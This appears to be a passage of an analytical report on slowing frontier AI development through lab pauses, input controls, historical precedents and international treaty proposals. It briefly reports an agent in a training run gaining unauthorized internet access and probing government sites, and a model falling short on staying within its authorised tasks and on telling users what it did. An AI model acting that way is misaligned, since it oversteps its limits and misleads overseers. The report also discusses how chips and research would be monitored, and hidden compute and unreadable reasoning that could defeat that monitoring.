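OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company promised to restart only with additional safeguards and expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

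OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed the resumption three weeks later, on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The public had learned of the pause itself when it was nearly half over.

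In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A different model had triggered the pause (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that matched GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*).

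Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on long professional tasks and cost less than a third as much per task. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release the scrapped model.

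That delayed a product but did not necessarily delay research by as much. Developers can learn from training a model even if they never sell it, and they can use it in their own research unless they restrict that too.

### Whether the pauses measurably slowed progress

Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The table converts the length of each restriction into index points, using the extreme assumption that the restriction stopped all progress while it lasted. Anthropic's summer pause is missing because the company did not say exactly how long it lasted.

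| Restriction | Length | Index points lost if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to environments | About 30 days | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Up to 39 days | 1.6 |

The real losses were probably smaller because much of the companies' research continued. Even these upper limits are too small to detect. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, the average lag had a statistical uncertainty of about two months, or 2.5 points. Epoch AI also revises old scores whenever it re-estimates the index. The most capable developers would have to stop completely for about two months, or work at half speed for four, for the loss to be as large as the statistical uncertainty.

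There is also no good comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same summer, so neither company's record shows how the other would have progressed without a pause. Chinese developers are a poor comparison because they were catching up with existing models. And the highest score on the index changes only when a developer releases a better model, which happens at irregular intervals.

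OpenAI's internal records show more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, although restrictions were in force throughout the month. The company had more chips and better coding agents than before, so the number might have been even higher without the restrictions. The records are evidence against a general halt in research, but they do not rule out a delay to the most important runs, because they count small and large experiments equally.

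### A ban confined to AI that improves AI

A much narrower proposal than a general pause would stop only the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could not train or use models for AI research, AI chip design or closely related programming. They could keep developing AI for biology, mathematics and most other fields. The proposal would restrict two inputs, the AI research that models do and the training tasks that teach them to do it, but not chips, other data or human researchers.

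The ban's immediate effect would probably be moderate. By mid-August AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. If AI makes technical staff 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as workers told METR, losing it would reduce their output to between 50% and 71% of its present level. Research would slow less than that if experiment compute is the main bottleneck. The ban would have a larger effect later, because it would prevent each generation of AI from speeding up work on the next.

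Companies could recover some of the loss by running experiments on the chips that had run research agents. OpenAI's August figures suggest that this shift can happen within a week. If research is limited mainly by compute for experiments, the ban would free up more of it, so a government that wanted a lasting slowdown might have to limit experiments too.

To find a breach, inspectors would need to check both how companies use their models and how they train them. Checking use seems feasible with a company's cooperation. OpenAI already classifies its agents' output by type of research activity, such as writing code, running experiments or planning. But inspectors would have to trust that the company's logs were complete.

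Limits on training methods would be more precise than limits on chips but much harder to check, because inspectors would have to examine the datasets and tasks that go into each large run. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its own systems could vet them. Its reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Outside inspectors would face the same volume of material and know less about it.

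A more basic difficulty is that AI research has no clear boundary. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, for work such as spreadsheets, slides and programming. According to ASCII.jp, it is also the first OpenAI release to reach "High" on the company's evaluation of AI self-improvement. A company could train a model on ordinary programming and find that it was also good at AI research.

Supporters of the narrow ban reply that AI's abilities are uneven and depend heavily on the tasks used in training. Developers could therefore build systems that were excellent at biology or mathematics but poor at AI research. Companies would also have less reason to cheat than under a total ban, because they could keep selling AI for everything else.

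The experiments on filtering biology and medicine out of training data give this reply some support. But AI research depends on general programming skill, which is hard to leave out of a commercial assistant. The ban therefore looks more workable for a model built for studying proteins than for a general assistant that writes code.

### Coordinated pacing

Anthropic uses "pacing" to mean both putting safety ahead of speed within a company when the two conflict and having rules across the field that keep competitors from racing each other. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that called for greater coordination.

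Companies that agree to coordinate must still decide which input to restrict. If they agreed to hold back large training runs, they could still improve their methods on smaller ones. If they agreed to suspend reinforcement learning, they could use the chips for pretraining. An agreement to delay releases would leave every input unrestricted and mainly affect customers, although it would also reduce the revenue that pays for more chips.

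Anthropic wants a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness is a real constraint, because competition law limits agreements between rivals to hold back their products. OpenAI's September pause shows why verification would also be difficult. Training had been running again for three weeks before the company announced it. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a 2026 pilot review. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Inspectors would need continuing access to training records or to the chips themselves to recognise a breach of a coordinated pause.

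The usual objection to pausing is that a careful developer falls behind while others continue. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew, in February 2026, its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone. Coordination is meant to answer this objection, but it can do so only if every developer close to the frontier joins the agreement and can see that the others are complying.

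### Amodei's extra year or two

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that laboratories should have enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they must, and that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a similar way to gain an extra year or two: blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. This would restrict finished models but leave chips, data, methods and labour unrestricted. With thresholds in place, evaluators could detect a breach by testing each model before the company released it or used it widely.

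The length of the delay would depend on how hard the safety standard was to meet. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own standard, and the company had a successor ready for release about seven weeks later. If developers can usually fix such problems in weeks, the rule would delay development by weeks. If nobody knows how to meet the standard, the rule would ban more capable models indefinitely. A delay of one or two years would require a standard that happened to take about that long to meet, or a separate limit on an input.

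Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors would do little to slow development. If each new model made researchers 20% more productive than the one before, they would lose a little under three days of work per model by waiting. Repeating the pauses of 2026 would not be enough either. Even if each two-week pause stopped all progress, a company would need 26 of them to lose a year.

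President Trump objects that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead over China, Condon reported. This is a serious objection because Chinese models have been measured at only about four to eight months behind American ones, less than the delay Amodei wants. One reply is that as Chinese developers approached a slowed frontier, they would have less to learn from American models and would need more compute and original research to go further. The lead would therefore shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. Over a year or two, a slowdown could still eliminate the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or remained short of chips.

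## Controls on single inputs in other fields

Governments have restricted single inputs in other fields for decades, so researchers have had time to measure the results. Some of these cases also have a good comparison group, which the chip controls and the laboratory pauses lack. Several of the restrictions had a large effect at first, but then people found ways around them. Controls on nuclear weapons material have lasted much longer.

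### Chemicals for making methamphetamine

In the early 1990s, illegal producers in the United States made methamphetamine mainly from ephedrine, an ingredient of cold medicines. Making ephedrine requires a complex industrial process, so its production is concentrated and illegal laboratories depend on diverting legal supplies (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*).

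In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

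Methamphetamine use had been rising before the closures, so a market that took eighteen months to regain its former size could still have been about eighteen months behind its earlier trend. Similarly, a temporary restriction on AI could leave a lasting delay even if progress later returned to full speed, unless developers made up the lost time.

Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that the authorities cut the supply again in 1998–99 and that drug prices rose again. It also reports that crime fell each time, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime after the 1995 closures.

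Producers also adapted to the wording of the law, switching after each change to whatever remained unregulated. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and the similar chemical pseudoephedrine in bulk powder, but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the rules on other products but exempted blister packs. Nvidia adapted to the first chip controls in a similar, though legal, way with its H800 chip.

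Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the cold medicines themselves. Dobkin and colleagues used the different starting dates to separate the laws' effects from national trends. They found that the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36%, but found no increase in quality-adjusted price and no change in consumption. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, including Mexico. The US Department of Justice reported that by late 2008, Mexican traffickers had adapted to limits on the chemicals too, using new smuggling routes, unrestricted derivatives and other production methods.

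Producers eventually replaced ephedrine almost completely with another chemical, phenyl-2-propanone. The DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) covers 706 seized samples that chemists analysed in detail. Producers had made 98.4% of them from phenyl-2-propanone, and their average purity was 95.5%. Producers had also used this chemical in the 1970s, until American controls in 1980 pushed them towards ephedrine. The samples may not represent the whole market, but they suggest that three decades of restrictions on ephedrine changed how producers made methamphetamine without making it less pure.

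### Federal money for stem-cell research

Human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated in 1998, can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines (populations of cells that researchers keep growing from a single source) that already existed. Researchers could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

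Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early studies in the field. For comparison, they counted papers citing 51 early studies of RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had its breakthrough in the same year, and the policy did not apply to it. They then estimated how far American stem-cell research fell behind research abroad, after allowing for the same gap in the comparison field:

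| Period | Shortfall in American research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the annual rate had largely recovered, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. If expected output was the same every year, the shortfalls still add up to nearly three years' worth of American research.

Researchers recovered by finding other funding and partners. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other institutions fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists there had to keep this work physically separate from federally funded research, which partly explains why the adjustment took years. Americans' papers with foreign coauthors fell behind only in 2001.

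The policy cannot have caused most of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and papers take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. Their method compares the United States with other countries, so it cannot show whether stem-cell research slowed worldwide. If some projects moved abroad, the world lost less research than the United States did.

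### China's limits on rare-earth exports

Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of metals, to make strong magnets for products such as electric cars and wind turbines. In 2010 China, which then produced nearly all the world's supply, cut its export quotas by about 40%. Some prices rose by as much as 4,500%, according to NDTV.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found that companies responded with a surge of innovation that made their use of rare earths more efficient. NDTV reports that the most exposed industries built up a 7.4% larger stock of rare-earth patents. These industries also increased their exports relative to less exposed ones.

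This happened even though rare earths are hard to replace. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that they are complements to other inputs. The production functions discussed earlier keep technology fixed, but a shortage of a complement makes it more profitable to invent ways of using less of it. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, halving the supply of one input while the others stay the same makes its relative price four times as high. Users then spend twice as much on it relative to other inputs, so an invention that saves a tenth of it is worth twice as much to them. At an elasticity of 2, their relative spending on it would fall by about 30%, and they would have less reason to look for ways to save it.

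In the researchers' model, these improvements offset the economic losses from the restriction. But patents are an imperfect measure of how much material companies saved. Better technology also did not end the world's dependence on China. Thakare and Verma write in *How China’s Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* that China still processes over 70% of rare earths, and that its broader export controls in 2025 exposed the same kinds of industry to shortages.

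The end of the first restriction may have contributed to this. China abolished its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Prices had already fallen far below their peak, which made it hard for alternative suppliers to survive. Molycorp, an American company that had revived rare-earth mining, went bankrupt that year.

### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

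Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb has been a weaker barrier than access to the material for one. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Obtaining the material requires either a plant to enrich uranium or a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium, and no other ordinary material can replace enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh declared material, seal containers and look for traces of undeclared work.

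Better bomb designs have not removed the need for fissile material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government later stated that 4 kilograms could be enough, a reduction of about a third over several decades. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance by about two-thirds every year.

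The controls have sometimes failed. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Pakistan and North Korea also built weapons. Enrichment became easier to hide as centrifuges replaced an older method that required enormous plants and much more electricity. Countries have also held back for reasons other than the controls on material. Many never wanted nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members access to civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections.

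### Pauses on research methods

Scientists and governments have also paused particular kinds of experiment. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The request covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and other molecular biology continued. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume under safety precautions, and formal American guidelines followed in 1976. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, so the pause probably did not delay the field for long, though there is no comparison group to confirm this.

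A second pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, covered gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The American government stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10. Scientists could still collect and sequence viruses, develop vaccines and improve the tools for editing genes. Laboratories abroad could continue the restricted experiments without American money. When the pause ended, officials began reviewing proposed experiments case by case.

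Both pauses left the surrounding science free to advance. A scientist who resumed a halted experiment could use better tools and whatever others had learned in the meantime. A ban on large AI training runs would have a similar effect if researchers could keep improving methods on small ones.

The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that limiting one method may do little to slow development, even if it achieves another goal. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. Radioactive fallout declined, but both countries kept developing new weapons.

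A temporary restriction can last well beyond its planned end if public opinion and the government support it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, then passed a law to phase out nuclear power altogether. It closed its last reactors in 2023.

### What made effects brief or lasting

The four restrictions on materials or money differed in several ways that could explain how long their effects lasted:

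| Restricted input | Main alternative | Sources of supply | Visibility to the authorities | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine chemicals, 1995 | Other suppliers, later a different recipe | Two suppliers provided more than half | Low once diverted from legal trade | Up to about 18 months |
| Federal stem-cell funding, 2001 | Private money and foreign partners | One government, but many other funders | High, through grant records | About six years |
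| Rare-earth exports, 2010 | More efficient use and new mines | China dominated | High at official ports | Price shock faded within years, dependence remained |
| Fissile material | None | A few countries and specialised plants | High at declared sites, lower at secret ones | Decades |

Restricting an input with few suppliers caused a larger first shock, but the small number of suppliers did not make the shock last. The DEA removed more than half the supply of methamphetamine chemicals by closing two companies, yet the market recovered quickly because producers could buy elsewhere. Fissile material also has few suppliers, but a country that cannot buy it has to build large, specialised plants to make it.

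Being able to see how people use an input helps enforce a restriction only if the rule also covers the alternatives. Officials could easily see how universities spent federal grants, and universities went to great expense to comply. American stem-cell research still recovered, because the policy allowed researchers to use non-federal money. Secrecy mattered more in the drug trade, where the alternatives were also illegal.

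How quickly people recovered depended largely on what they had to find or build. Finding a new seller took a drug producer months, while getting donors and a separate laboratory took a university several years. A new mine or enrichment plant can take a decade. Advance warning shortens the adjustment because users can stockpile the input or start looking for alternatives before a restriction begins.

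Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from one another or from differences in demand. Drug producers, for example, could earn large profits by evading the law, while most governments had reasons not to build a bomb besides a shortage of plutonium.

### Where AI fits

AI chips are more like fissile material than ephedrine. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nobody knows how to train a frontier model without large numbers of chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Large clusters also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

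The comparison with fissile material is weaker in other respects. Companies already own millions of AI chips and use them for ordinary business, whereas few civilian users need weapons-grade uranium. A developer can rent chips in another country without moving them, as Chinese companies have done. Above all, a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but researchers have found no comparable minimum for the compute behind a given AI capability. A control on chips could therefore start out like a control on fissile material but become more like a control on drug chemicals as the number of chips needed for a given capability falls.

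Algorithms resemble drug recipes and bomb designs in that anyone who learns one can easily copy it. A ban on publishing research could slow the spread of new methods but could not recall those already published. The drug trade also shows that producers can return to an old method when the law makes the current one harder to use, and improve it until it works just as well. AI developers might do the same with methods they abandoned because other approaches worked better at large scale.

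The rare-earth case suggests that a shortage of chips would encourage developers to find ways to save compute. The extra incentive may be smaller in AI, because compute is already among developers' largest costs and they work hard to save it. Rare earths were cheap before 2010, so many manufacturers had less reason to economise on them. A lasting chip shortage could still shift AI research towards methods that suit smaller training runs.

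Limits on public research funding would probably slow AI less than they slowed stem-cell science. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government that withdrew its funding would mainly affect universities. To affect the leading developers, it would have to restrict how they use private money. Some researchers would then probably move abroad or work with colleagues there, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

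## Proposals for comprehensive restriction, and what happens when limits end

If chips were controlled the way fissile material is, developers would still be free to find methods that need fewer chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that restricts both chips and methods. They work at MIRI and want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

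The agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries could join. The United States and China would each have a veto on an executive council. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants such an agreement yet. They think that it would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that later advances in AI could make it less effective.

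### Caps on training

The draft sets these limits on training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Every model in the earlier comparison of American and Chinese developers used more than 10^24 FLOP. But Kimi K2.5, which scored close to GPT-5, used only about six times that amount. At the yearly gains estimated for the most capable models, better methods could close that gap in a year to a year and a half.

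The separate limit on further training applies to existing models, which developers could keep improving if only new models were capped. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Judging by the figures given earlier, DeepSeek used roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, slightly more than this limit would have allowed.

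For runs in the middle band, developers would have to show the technical body their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods from an approved list. This review might reveal whether a developer had found a better method, which a cap on operations alone would not. If methods improved unexpectedly, the head of the technical body could also tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days. Any extension would need the council's agreement.

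Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A law that explicitly bans superintelligence, such as the one Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders seek, would be hard to enforce in advance for the same reason. The draft avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

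### Control of chips

To enforce a cap on operations, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Member countries would therefore have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips in place, while owners of small clusters might have to move theirs and use them remotely.

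The 16-chip limit is meant to fit the training caps. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Near the 16-chip limit, enforcement would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants.

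Some proposals would track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations because each government would suspect the other of hiding chips.

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, because tracking existing chips would achieve little if factories could send new ones elsewhere. Any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter, even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The council could also limit yearly chip production, so that a country that withdrew would not already have enough chips to build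 superintelligence quickly.

Owners might still use declared chips for forbidden training. Inspectors could watch for this with cameras and by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or they could rerun a job to check the owner's description of it. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting owners run finished models. If no method gave enough assurance, owners would have to switch their chips off. Secure devices built into the chips might eventually replace inspectors, but the draft cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop.

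### Limits on research

AI methods could still improve even if chips were completely controlled, so the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, ways of making them, and distributed training, which might let developers train large models secretly outside the monitored sites. The technical body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision. Members would have to ban the rest, including funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

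Sudden advances are also a concern. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump could come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would reveal almost nothing.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions have basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could probably follow the people who run today's largest projects, but they would be less likely to notice a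 small group trying something new.

The draft permits people to keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem capable of speeding up AI research much. That assumption is weaker now, because by August 2026 AI agents were doing much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. Interviews with researchers might not reveal what AI agents were doing on permitted chips. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive measures.

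### Objections and replies

Policing research is the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues agree that it is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary because if only compute or only methods are limited, capabilities can still rise through the other. They also cite precedents from the United States. Information about nuclear weapons has been secret by default under American law since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, and the government used arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996.

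These precedents show that a government can restrict research, but they don't show that it could restrict AI research. Courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule violates free speech. Knowledge of AI methods is already widespread in private companies. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

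States outside the agreement are another weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement would deny chips to non-members and offer members access to AI infrastructure. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, if necessary, disrupt its project.

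The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the main models for the draft agreement, did not stop four countries from acquiring nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues conclude that their agreement must be stricter, because a single superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic. Members would therefore need to be willing to confront any country that refused to stop, perhaps including one with nuclear weapons.

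The agreement would also concentrate power. Two governments could veto decisions about AI research throughout the coalition, and officials would monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest shared controls, narrow powers and transparency to limit abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders could control it. If it is far away, the monitoring would create a risk of abuse now in order to prevent a more distant risk.

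A long halt would give up the benefits of more capable AI and impose costs on industry and investors. Existing models would remain available, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the remaining losses. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably reject a halt lasting decades.

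### What governments could lose by waiting

Governments could avoid these costs for now and act only once the danger was clearer. Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, examined which developments would make a later agreement harder. He rated how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new approaches that need much less training compute, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
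| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips, spread of chip production, failure of research restrictions, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways of defeating chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal of inspections, lack of will to enforce the rules |

These are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, but the differences have clear reasons. A government that has refused inspections can change its mind and, with enough political effort, bring hidden chips back into declared sites, but nobody can make people forget a published algorithm. The table suggests that delay does more lasting damage to limits on methods than to limits on chips, although Barnett warns that chips too could spread too widely for governments ever to regain control of them.

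Dangerous models are hard to contain because they are easy to copy. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training creates many copies of a model on different machines. Even an honest developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

The 16-chip limit would not help much here. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model in a cluster too small to declare. A limit designed to prevent large training runs can therefore still allow people to run a model that has already been trained. This is a strong reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, but governments would have to act without knowing exactly when that will be. Barnett points out that we may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

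He thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research, but that depends on how far the cap is below the amount of compute a dangerous model would need. If a dangerous model would need ten times the permitted compute, the cap would work for seven months to two years at the rates of algorithmic progress he cites. A lower cap would last longer, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

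Barnett suggests cheaper preparations that would keep a later halt possible without starting one now. Governments could find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location and keep chip production in a few countries. They could also encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them, which would keep the chips easier to find. However, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres shows that renting needs its own controls.

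### Plan A: more chips, fewer new methods

Perhaps no agreement could sustain a halt for decades. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a delay of intermediate length. Under its Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

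Plan A is partial by design. From about 2030 it largely pauses software progress but allows computing power to keep growing. The two countries would locate almost all existing chips, control the supply of new ones and audit each other's data centres. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, so that neither gained an advantage.

In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend. Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause could continue indefinitely if the problem was still unsolved.

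Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan does not go more slowly mainly because of the worry that the deal would collapse before achieving anything. Nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also contributed some of the scenario's text.

A country might also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 of every ten million chips, comparable to the more than 100,000 that OpenAI used for its largest training run. The project calculates that a country would still need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually make secret projects easier, which is a further reason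 not to wait too long.

The preference for hardware over software is partly about safety. With more compute, developers can run large models that reason in readable text, which people and other AI systems can check. Relying on better software may instead lead developers to "neuralese", a form of internal reasoning that people cannot read. A secret project can also obtain leaked methods more easily than a data centre full of chips.

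Under Plan A, however, frontier training centres would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Publication should make dangerous practices easier to spot and the agreement easier to enforce. An international consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

In the discussion of the announcement, a reader objected that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the spread of research instead. Another participant replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it secretly, which might destabilize the deal. A co-author of the scenario added that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to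 judge the risks, but was open to a stricter version if governments wanted one and could limit the harm. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an option.

The plan also relies on AI to help make later AI safe. Astral Codex Ten expects that strict security could contain AI at the level of top human experts even if it was not fully trustworthy. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can be confident of this. There might be no AI that is both weak enough to use safely and strong enough to solve the problem quickly. If they are right, the extra years of AI-assisted research would be worth much less than Plan A assumes.

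### The dry tinder objection

The strategy could make matters worse if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of compute to flammable structures that a city builds while holding back a fire. Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and might take about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

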